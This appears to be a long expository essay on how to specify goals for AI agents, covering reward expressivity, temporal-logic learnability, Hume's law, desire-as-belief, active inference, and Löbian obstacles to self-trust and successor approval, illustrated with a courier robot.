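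The reward at the second ward can't depend on what the robot left at the first, because the state doesn't record that choice. If it did, the designer could reward the robot for leaving something different. A *reward machine* keeps such a record in a small automaton whose state determines which rewards apply. A utility function on whole histories can also express the goal, by giving 1 to the two acceptable histories and 0 to the others. The example therefore counts against splitting preferences into separate steps, but it doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

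Another counterexample involves states that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that two policies differing only in such a state always get the same value. A designer may prefer a courier that would stop for an ambulance to one that wouldn't, but if no ambulance ever comes, no reward function can give the first courier a higher value.

Such cases also arise when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less similar to each other. They also showed that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

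They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that their theory offers counterexamples but no general conditions for when a task is expressible. A designer can therefore check a particular case but has no simple rule that covers all of them.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

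In logic, one can easily write the goal for the two wards as "cake at the first ward and fruit at the second, or fruit at the first and cake at the second", and ask the robot to maximize the probability that this is true. *Linear temporal logic* adds operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends logical objectives for tasks such as patrolling between several points while avoiding obstacles, where a reward function can be hard to read and may not match what the designer wants.

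But a temporal-logic formula is either true or false of each history, so it can't express the four levels of value in the courier's table.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They counted one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This test is demanding because it covers how an objective ranks all policies, including bad ones. They chose it because training often fails to find the best policy, and a correct ranking of the others is still useful when that happens.

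Their result is a partial ranking with no practical winner. Each of these five can express a task that the other four can't:

- *Linear temporal logic* maximizes the probability that a formula is true.
- *Reward machines* let rewards depend on a limited memory of the past.
- *Limit-average rewards* count the average reward per step in the long run, without discounting.
- *Regularized reinforcement learning* adds a term that depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.
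- *Outer nonlinear Markov rewards* apply a further function to the expected total, for example to aim for a target instead of a maximum.

Some formalisms at the top of the ranking can express everything below them, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these are practical to optimize in general.

One of the 17 assigns a number to each whole history and maximizes the expected number, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It covers temporal logic, since it can give 1 to histories in which the formula is true and 0 to the rest. But it can't express every regularized objective. Suppose a bank wants its cash courier to choose between two streets by tossing a coin, and values the unpredictability itself. The value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two streets, so it can't be higher than both. Someone who prefers the toss breaks the independence axiom. (If the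 bank only wants to avoid robbers who learn the route, it can include robberies in the histories, and the problem goes away.)

### The price of "always"

Temporal logic has a different weakness when a goal covers an unlimited future, because a tiny change in a repeated risk can move the chance of success from 1 to 0. Suppose a robot must *always* avoid the street by the school, and it parks on a hill every night. If its brakes never fail, its chance of satisfying the goal is 1. If they fail with a probability of one in a million each night, and the robot then rolls into the street, its chance of avoiding the street for n nights is 0.999999ⁿ. That is still about 0.999 after 1,000 nights and takes some 1,900 years to fall to a half, but over an endless future it goes to 0.

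A discounted reward hardly changes. If the penalty for rolling into the street is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the expected discounted penalty rises from 0 to about 0.0001, because failures in the distant future are discounted to almost zero.

This matters because an agent that learns from experience never knows the probabilities exactly. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, illustrate the problem with two environments that are hard to tell apart. In simplified form, a robot has to press one of two buttons at every step, and its goal is never to fall into a pit. Each press does nothing with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, one button takes the robot to safety and the other drops it into the pit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Always pressing the safe button guarantees that the robot meets its goal, while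 always pressing the other leads to the pit with probability 1.

If the robot practises with N presses, its chance of seeing either button do anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 0.1% for 1,000 presses and a p of one in a million. If it sees neither button do anything, it can only guess. For any N, p can be so small that the robot will almost certainly learn nothing from practising.

Researchers call a goal *PAC-learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if a designer can state in advance how much experience is enough for an agent to do nearly as well as possible, with high probability, whatever the environment's transition probabilities are. Yang and colleagues proved that a temporal-logic goal is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement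 Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that goals of the form "always stay safe" are not PAC-learnable. The courier's goals are learnable because D has a deadline and Q covers one morning, but a rule never to drive past the school for as long as the robot exists would not be.

Alur and colleagues show that no translation of "always" or "eventually" into a discounted reward for an agent to learn from works for all transition probabilities, even with a reward machine. Suppose a robot's goal is to reach the customer eventually, its reward is 1 on arrival, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A slow route that is certain to arrive after 50 steps is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A quick route that arrives after one step with a probability of 0.1, and otherwise never, is worth 0.09. An agent maximising this reward would take the quick route, although it usually fails. Raising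 γ fixes this case, but for any fixed γ the same problem occurs in some slower environment. Limit-average rewards can express both kinds of goal, but they are also sensitive to tiny changes in probability.

Later work makes learning possible, but with compromises. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) offers an algorithm with a guarantee, but the amount of experience it needs depends on some knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) discounts the logic itself, which removes the sensitivity to tiny changes. However, discounting weakens the meaning of "always", since a violation in the distant future hardly affects the result.

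## The view that goals are a kind of belief, or follow from beliefs

So far, the courier's designer has supplied its goals as axioms, conditions or numbers. A robot that knew enough might not need to be given goals. It might work out from the facts that it ought to deliver the parcel by noon, or wanting to deliver the parcel might just be believing that delivering it would be good. In either case, the robot's goals would be more like its conclusions about traffic than like axioms.

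### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers have developed this complaint into Hume's law, the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, such as one about what someone ought to do. If the law holds, a robot whose axioms only describe the world can't prove that it ought to deliver anything.

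Stated this simply, the law is false. The logician Arthur Prior, who had earlier defended it, published counterexamples in 1960. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reproduces the best known of them, which starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. Because "A or B" follows from A, this premise entails:

- Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

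Hume's law fails whether or not this sentence is normative. If it is, Prior has derived a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise. If it isn't, we can use it as a descriptive premise and add another, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is normative.

Pigden thought this was a conjuring trick. The same steps lead from tea-drinking to "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", which tells us nothing about hedgehogs. The first argument would remain valid if any other phrase replaced "ought to be shot". He therefore restated the law so that it excludes only conclusions in which "ought" can't be replaced in this way. But his proof doesn't cover logical words such as "or", so he had to deny that "ought" is a logical word, and therefore that the logic of obligation is a genuine logic.

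Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, found a repair that avoids this denial. In her logic, some possible worlds are ideal, and "it ought to be that p" is true if p is true in all the ideal worlds. To test whether a sentence is normative, one keeps the facts as they are and changes which worlds count as ideal. The sentence is normative if such a change can take it from true to false. Her version of the law is:

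*Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion, unless the premises guarantee that the conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal.*

To prove this, suppose that the exception doesn't apply. Then there is a situation in which the premises are true and some choice of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises are still true under that choice because they are descriptive, so they don't entail the conclusion.

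Prior's first argument falls under the exception, because if tea-drinking is common, his "or" sentence is true whatever is ideal. His second argument has the premise that tea-drinking is not common, so whether its premises are all true depends on whether New Zealanders ought to be shot. Together, the premises are therefore normative, and the law doesn't apply to them.

An earlier repair by Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, had no such exception. They counted a sentence as normative only if, in every situation where it is true, some change in which worlds count as ideal would make it false. Prior's "or" sentence fails this test and isn't descriptive either, so their law didn't cover it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, also objected that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", because anything true in every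 possible world is true in the ideal ones too.

Russell's exception also covers this case and the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the courier robot can't possibly deliver the parcel by noon, it follows that the robot isn't obliged to. The premise is descriptive and the conclusion is about what the robot ought to do, but the conclusion holds whichever worlds are ideal.

These exceptions don't help a robot find a goal, because they allow the same conclusions for every standard. Suppose the courier and the reversed robot, which would rather lose parcels than deliver them, have the same map and clock. Any "ought" that one can deduce from these, the other can deduce too. If the facts don't determine whether the parcel arrives, neither robot can deduce that the parcel ought to arrive.

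To get further, the robot needs another premise, such as "the robot ought to do what customers order". Together with the fact that the customer ordered delivery by noon, this entails that the robot ought to deliver by noon. But the new premise is itself normative, so the designer has only replaced one posited goal with a more general one. (An engineer can deduce from the robot's program that it *has* the goal D, but that only describes the robot.)

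### Beliefs that motivate

The law concerns only deduction. In his review of Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) points out that her proof works in much the same way for other pairs of claims. With similar qualifications, one can't deduce a claim about the future from claims about the past, or a universal claim from claims about particular cases. Nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about the future. The courier can't deduce tomorrow's traffic from today's, but it can have a well-founded opinion about it. So there might also be facts about what is good, and a clever enough agent might come to know them.

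The philosopher John Danaher built an objection on this possibility, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 9* reproduces. He calls it the motivating belief objection:

1. Some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them.
2. More intelligent agents have more true beliefs.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent must have certain goals and can't have certain others.

If the motivating beliefs are moral ones, a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally without anyone having given it moral goals.

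Danaher was criticizing the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. One of his examples is an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a machine whose urgent goal is to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

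Hume also held that beliefs alone never motivate action without some desire. This is a claim about minds, unlike the law about proofs, and if it is true, the objection fails at its first step. Bostrom prefers not to rely on it and gives three reasons why his thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.
- An agent might be as intelligent as one likes without acquiring those particular beliefs.
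- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system that has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reject the first reply by arguing that moral beliefs would do the overriding. He finds the second reply harder to defeat, and it seems the strongest. Suppose a robot always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and no part of its program can alter the utility function. If it comes to store the sentence "delivering parcels is wrong" among its beliefs, that may change its predictions, for example about whether people will try to stop it, but not how much a delivery is worth in the calculation.

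The realist can answer that a sentence with so little effect on the robot's choices isn't a moral belief. That may be right, but the robot still plans just as well without the belief, and Bostrom's argument needs only that. Bostrom also allows that such an agent might not be fully rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning, including at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

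The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked, or that all goals are equally likely to arise.

### Desire as belief about what is good

The remaining possibility is that a desire is itself a belief that something would be good. In *Desire as belief*, David Lewis (1988) defended Hume against this idea by stating it precisely and trying to derive a contradiction from it. He published a simpler argument in 1996.

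Let A be "the parcel arrives by noon" and A* be "it would be good for the parcel to arrive by noon". Let C(A) be the agent's degree of belief in A and V(A) be how much it desires A, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that every proposition A has a counterpart A* such that, for every rational agent,

V(A) = C(A*)

A robot that is 70% sure that a timely arrival would be good therefore desires it to degree 0.7. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out the trouble in these steps:

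1. By the thesis, V(A) = C(A*).
2. The thesis must still hold after the agent learns that A is true. Its degree of belief in A* is then C(A*|A), the probability of A* given A, so this is also how much it now desires A.
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much the agent desires A.
4. So C(A*|A) = C(A*).

The third step, which Bradley and List call invariance, is consistent with the fact that people often stop wanting things once they have them. V(A) measures how good the agent expects things to be if A is true. It is an average over the ways A could come true, so it already takes A for granted.

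Step 4 concludes that A and A* are independent, so whether the parcel arrives has no bearing on whether its arrival would be good. Ordinary evidence can destroy this independence. Suppose the robot starts by giving each of the four combinations of A and A* a probability of 1/4, so that C(A*) and C(A*|A) are both 1/2. A reliable dispatcher then tells it that A and A* aren't both true. The other three combinations now have a probability of 1/3 each. C(A*) is 1/3, but C(A*|A) is 0, because in the only remaining case where the parcel arrives, its arrival isn't good. The robot would have to desire the parcel's arrival both to degree 1/3 and to degree 0.

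Lewis's original argument used evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that such a shift changes C(A*) by a linear formula and V(A) by a ratio of two linear formulas, so except in trivial cases some shift will make the two unequal. Lewis thought the standard rules for updating beliefs were not negotiable, so he gave up the thesis.

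Bradley and List prefer to question invariance. If the robot's opinions about what happens are independent of its opinions about what is good, and it receives evidence only about what happens, then a version of the thesis is true and so is invariance. The dispatcher's message caused trouble because it was about both what happens and what is good. After such a message, there is no reason to expect the robot's desires to stay the same. It has learned that if the parcel arrives, that won't be good, so learning that the parcel has arrived would change its view of whether the arrival is good.

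This reply seems to largely answer the charge of contradiction. *Desire Expectation Invariance* also rejects Lewis's invariance assumption as false. Campbell (2017) argues in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* that Lewis's own principles refute an assumption his argument needs.

Another way to avoid Lewis's proof is to let A* vary from agent to agent. The thesis as Lewis states it requires the same proposition for everyone, but "good" might be more like "here", whose reference depends on the speaker. Hájek and Pettit show that the proof fails if A* can change with the agent's beliefs and desires. Lewis had noticed this possibility but thought it made the thesis too easy to satisfy. For any desire of strength 0.7, one can probably find some proposition that the agent believes to degree 0.7, but that proposition need not be about what is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established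 ethical theories do make goodness or rightness depend on the agent, so the choice of A* needn't be arbitrary.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, tried to avoid Lewis's argument by measuring desire differently. Lewis's V(A) weighs outcomes by how likely they are given A, whereas causal decision theory weighs them by what A would bring about. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replied that Lewis's argument can be rebuilt for some versions of causal decision theory, and that the version that blocks it has other problems.

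The thesis also ignores *how* good things are. Suppose one delivery is certain to do good worth 1, and another has an even chance of doing good worth 10 and otherwise does none. The robot is surer that the first is good, but most people would want the second more. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed instead that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, which here is 1 for the first delivery and 5 for the second. He showed that this is consistent with decision theory, and thought that Hume's followers and their opponents could both accept it.

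A designer could build a robot on Broome's principle. Its desires would then change with its beliefs about goodness, and D would no longer be an axiom. But the robot would need a way to get from evidence to beliefs about goodness, and by Hume's law it can't deduce these from descriptive premises alone. The designer would have to add a premise like "what customers ask for is usually good". As with the Gödel machine, she would also have to write a routine that makes the robot act on these beliefs.

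### A goal written as a prediction

Even if goals aren't beliefs about goodness, they may have the same mathematical form as beliefs. Levine describes an approach from neuroscience called *active inference*, in which "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". The goal is a probability distribution g over the agent's observations, and it gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. The *surprise* of an observation x is −log g(x), so observations that are less likely under g are more surprising. The agent looks for a policy with low expected surprise. In Levine's example, a creature's g puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is therefore surprising, so the creature puts on a coat.

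Suppose the courier robot's g assigns a probability of 0.9 to "delivered" and 0.1 to "not delivered". Using natural logarithms, the surprise is about 0.11 for a delivery and 2.30 for a failure. A policy that delivers with probability 0.8 has an expected surprise of 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 0.54. A policy that delivers with probability 0.5 has an expected surprise of about 1.20, so the robot prefers the first policy.

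This is expected utility in another notation. If the utility of an observation x is log g(x), and utilities add up over time, then the policy with the least expected surprise also has the highest expected utility. One can also turn any bounded utility function on observations into a g. If a delivery is worth 10 and a failure 0, g must make deliveries e¹⁰ times as probable as failures, which gives a delivery a probability of about 0.99995.

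Active inference adds a second term, for information. The agent takes a policy's expected surprise and subtracts the information it expects its observations to provide about the hidden state of the world. A utility maximizer that doesn't know which streets are open will look at a traffic board only if this improves its plan enough to be worth the time, whereas an active-inference agent values the information directly. According to Levine, this is a substitute for planning far ahead that takes less computation.

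The extra term can also change what the agent aims at. Suppose the only hidden fact is whether the parcel arrived, and the robot will observe this without error. The less certain the result is beforehand, the more the observation tells it. Levine's formula then gives these scores, where lower is better:

| Chance of delivery | Expected surprise | Expected information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
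| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

If the agent minimizes only expected surprise, certain delivery is best. If the information term is included, the best policy delivers exactly nine times in ten, matching g, and even a 0.8 chance of delivery is better than certainty. A designer who wants the parcel delivered every time would have to set g very close to 1 or leave out the information term. So the choice of 0.9 affects which policy is best, which the scale of a utility function normally doesn't.

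A well-known objection to treating goals as predictions is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The courier could park in an unlit garage and correctly predict darkness all day. Levine gives the standard answers, which are that the agent measures surprise against g rather than its own forecasts, and that it also values information, which a dark room doesn't provide. If g gives "delivered" a probability of 0.9, a day in the garage is surprising relative to g, even if the robot predicted it accurately. The first answer works only because g isn't a forecast. The robot in the garage expects not to deliver the parcel, but its g still gives "delivered" 0.9.

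Suppose the robot did treat g as a forecast and updated it. It might count its initial 0.9 as nine deliveries in ten trips. After ten failures in a row, it would have nine deliveries in twenty trips, so g would give "delivered" 0.45 and "not delivered" 0.55. Failure would now be the less surprising result, and a robot that minimized expected surprise would start avoiding deliveries because it had revised its goal to match its failures.

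So g can have the mathematical form of a belief, but the robot must not correct it when observations conflict with it. Direction of fit becomes a rule about which distribution may change. This rule isn't enough to make g a goal, because in Levine's setup the agent's model of how its actions affect the world also stays fixed. If that model wrongly implies that Mill Street is open, the robot plans badly rather than trying to open Mill Street, because its program uses the model to predict each policy's results and uses g to choose between policies.

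## Whether an agent that acts on proofs can trust its own reasoning

Suppose the courier robot acts only on what it can prove, and someone offers it one of two boxes. The first box contains 5 dollars. The second contains 10 dollars if the robot's axioms are consistent, and nothing if they aren't. The axioms are in fact consistent, so the second box is better, but the robot takes the first because it can't prove that the second contains anything.

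### What Gödel's theorems imply about goals

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems that contain a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. If such a system is consistent, then:

- some statement about whole numbers is independent of its axioms;
- it can't prove its own consistency.

The second theorem makes sense because one can code proofs as numbers, so that "there is a proof of a contradiction" becomes a statement of arithmetic. It explains why the robot is stuck. (A Gödel machine can't prove the consistency that its guarantee assumes either.)

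People sometimes conclude that no agent could keep a fixed goal for good:

1. An agent's goals are axioms of a formal system.
2. By Gödel's first theorem, the system is incomplete.
3. So the goals are defective, and a clever enough agent will have to change them.

The third line needs another premise, that a goal is defective if the agent can't prove how well every action serves it. This premise doesn't follow from Gödel's theorems, and it isn't plausible. For most opening moves, a chess program can't calculate whether the move leads to a win, but this doesn't make checkmate a defective goal.

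The goal of getting as much money as possible gives each of the two boxes a definite value, but the robot doesn't know one of the values. It could accept a new axiom, "my old axioms are consistent", and would then take the 10 dollars. That would change its beliefs about arithmetic but not its goal. The enlarged system would have an unprovable statement of its own, as would any system that combined the same arithmetic with a different goal.

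### Löb's theorem

Even if the robot can't prove everything, one might expect it to trust the proofs it does find. Let T be the theory it reasons in, and let □P be the arithmetical statement that T proves P. To trust T about P is to accept □P → P, which means that if P is provable, it is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about when T can establish this:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

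So T can prove that P is true if T proves it only when T can prove P itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Consider the seemingly harmless claim that if T proves the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true. If T could prove this claim, T would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

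One can derive the theorem from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. Add ¬P to T as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□P, that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding ¬P to T causes no contradiction. The new theory can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the new theory must be inconsistent.
5. So T contradicts ¬P, which means that T proves P.

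Conversely, as Levine points out, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If P is a contradiction, then □P → P is the statement that T is consistent, and by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if it proves a contradiction.

### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applied this to agents that build other agents. Suppose the courier wants to hand its round to a cleverer robot with the same goal, G. Both robots reason in T, and each performs an action b only if it has proved b → G, meaning that G will hold if it does b.

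The old robot can't predict which actions the new one will choose. If it could, it would hardly need a cleverer successor. So it has to rely on what it knows about how the new robot chooses:

1. According to its program, the new robot does b only if T proves b → G.
2. So if the new robot does b, then □(b → G).
3. To conclude that b → G, the old robot needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves b → G.

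The old robot can therefore approve its successor only if it can itself prove that each action the successor might take serves G. If the new robot is to choose among a million routes, the old one has to check all million, so it gains nothing by leaving the round to its successor.

The problem arises even though the robots have the same goal and the same axioms, and even though T may well be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. It also arises with only one robot, because tomorrow's version of the courier is another agent whose proofs today's version hasn't seen. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine considering a change to its own code can't even affirm that its reasoning *before* the change is sound.

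In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a sequence of agents shares one theory, and each agent can continue, quit or explode. Each looks for a proof that some action yields at least a given utility, starting with the highest. Ideally the sequence would continue forever, but self-trust can fail in this model, depending on which utilities the agents consider.

Löb's theorem does allow an agent to accept a proof it can check. If the new robot hands over its whole proof that a route is safe, the old robot can check each line, and T then proves that the route is safe. But T can't prove in advance that the conclusions of proofs it hasn't seen are true. One remedy in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* is therefore to make the second agent a theorem-proving assistant that doesn't act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean barring changes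 to some of its code. The drawback for the courier is that every decision has to wait for the slower robot.

### A staircase of theories

The old robot could also give its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about the world. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. Each theory after T₀ can prove that the results of the theory below it are true, but none can prove this about its own results. A robot that reasons in T₃ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₂, and so on down to T₀, where the robot can't approve any successor.

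Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for agents that can keep improving, but in this sequence of theories each generation can prove less than its parent. The first theory also fixes the number of generations, so starting at T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the problem.

Marcello Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories, now known as Marcello's waterfall, in which each theory proves the next one sound. According to *Vingean Reflection*, it leads to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the courier robot's goal is that the parcel arrives eventually. Each day it can deliver the parcel or leave it for the next day's robot, and it chooses an action that it has proved will lead to delivery. Today's robot trusts tomorrow's to act only on correct proofs that the parcel will arrive. It can therefore prove that leaving the parcel will lead to delivery, and does so. Every later robot reasons the same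 way, so the parcel never arrives, even though each robot has a proof that it will.

*Vingean Reflection* lists two designs that avoid this. In one, the *consistency waterfall*, each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, not that everything the next one proves is true. This is enough for a goal like "the robot never drives past the school", at least in a world whose course one can compute. If the robot did pass the school, it would do so at some particular step, and the next theory could prove this by calculating that far ahead. If that theory is consistent, it can't also prove that the robot never passes the school. Consistency isn't enough for "the parcel arrives eventually". If the parcel never arrives, no calculation up to a particular step would show this, so a consistent theory may still prove that the parcel arrives.

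The other design, *parametric polymorphism*, gives all the robots the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. Roughly, if the theory proves a statement about κ, a robot may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1. Suppose the goal is to avoid accidents for κ steps. The old robot can conclude from its successor's proof that there will be no accident for κ − 1 steps after the handover, and its own step brings the total to κ. Since each handover lowers the number by one, the robots can't rely on an endless series of postponements. However, they have to replace "never" with "not for κ steps", without knowing how large κ is.

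Other researchers let a system's theory grow stronger but require outside approval for the changes. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that any change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that one can still prove properties of the whole system. Related software, *climber*, lets a proposer (eventually a language model) suggest new kinds of axiom to strengthen the theory. A small checking program admits them only with a certificate, written in an independent language, that they are sound. Someone still has to trust that language, which by Gödel's second theorem can't prove its own consistency.

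### The five and the ten

An agent that acts on proofs can also go wrong about its own next action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with. It ends up with whatever it takes, so U = A. The program works like this:

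- It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5, then U = x, and if A = 10, then U = y".
- If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5.
- Otherwise, it takes the 10.

If the program searches for long enough, it takes the 5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. Let P be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
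2. The program will find the proof and take the 5.
3. It then ends up with 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's theory can prove this, since the argument uses only the program's code and the rule U = A.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. P is true. The program takes the 5 because of what P implies about taking the 10, and that implication holds only because the program takes the 5. More computation doesn't help, and the program never observes the result of taking the 10 because it always takes the 5.

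Nesov's agent could make a similar mistake once it had proved which action it would take. The program with the two bills doesn't need to know its action beforehand. If it proved the misleading statement about its options, it would act in a way that made the statement true, and by Löb's theorem this means it can prove the statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by making 10 the default. If the program instead accepts whatever it first proves about the two actions, the result depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

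The usual repair is to make the program do the opposite of what it proves it will do. It first searches for a proof that it won't take the 10, and if it finds one, it takes the 10 immediately. Step 2 of the loop then fails. A proof of P would lead to a proof that the program takes the 5 and not the 10, and if the first search is long enough to find that proof, the program takes the 10. If the program's theory is consistent, it can't have proved that the program wouldn't take the 10, so no such spurious proof exists.

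*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents this as a dilemma. Agents that go along with proofs about their own actions risk spurious proofs, while agents that may defy them have trouble with *troll bridge* problems. In one such problem, a robot gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays put. If the robot crosses and its theory is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the robot loses 10. Let B be the statement "if the robot crosses, it loses 10".

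1. Suppose that B is provable.
2. The robot would then cross only if it had also proved that crossing gains 10, or if it had proved that it wouldn't cross and was defying the proof.
3. If it does cross, its theory can prove that it crosses by following its program. This contradicts what it proved in either case, so the theory is inconsistent.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, so B is true.
5. So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem, B is provable.

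The robot stays where it is, although its theory is consistent and the bridge is safe. The repair prevents the bad choice between two banknotes but leads to a bad choice at the bridge, which is a rather contrived case. That may be an improvement, but the underlying difficulty remains, because the robot still has to work out what would happen if it did something that it won't do, and a plain "if … then" doesn't express that.

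### A finite world

Löb's theorem applies to theories with enough arithmetic, and these have only infinite models, because there is always a next number. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that our universe is finite, so AI systems can be defined using only finite sets, which avoids the mathematical problems of infinite ones. An agent in a finite environment could reason with a theory that has a finite model. Such a theory is consistent because it has a model, and one can settle any question about a given finite model by checking every case.

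This is logically correct, but an agent can rarely check every case. A robot with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states. At a billion states a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. The robot is also smaller than the world it is part of, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, so it can't store a complete model of that world. It would have to go back to proofs or estimates.

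Just limiting the length of proofs doesn't help either. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that look only for proofs up to length k, provided k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that this version holds under a weaker assumption than Critch's, because the proof inside the system that another proof is correct can have a length that is any polynomial in the length of the original, such as its square, and not just a fixed multiple of it. How large k has to be in practice is an open problem, according to Levine. These results concern theories with full arithmetic, so they don't refute Hibbard's proposal, but they show that a robot with limited time can still run into the obstacle.

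Hibbard also has a reply that doesn't depend on the size of the universe. Since it is hard to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, he proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

### Confidence in place of proof

An agent that settles for probabilities needs a way to assign them to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this with a kind of stock market. As Levine explains, each statement has a price between 0 and 1 that changes from day to day while a slow process generates theorems. The prices must prevent any trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and takes limited risk from making an unlimited profit. If the prices kept undervaluing statements that later turned out to be theorems, for instance, a trader could keep profiting by buying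 them.

The robot with the two boxes could then assign a probability to its own consistency. If that probability is 0.8, the second box is worth 8 dollars in expectation, so the robot takes it. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of self-trust, which says roughly that if a statement's probability today is conditioned on its probability being above 0.9 on some later day, the result is at least about 0.9. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove the corresponding principle for its own proofs, that any statement it proves is true.

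But these guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't limit how wrong the prices may be when the robot has to choose a box. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version. Their first theorem is about an agent that uses its initial beliefs to choose its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, both policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

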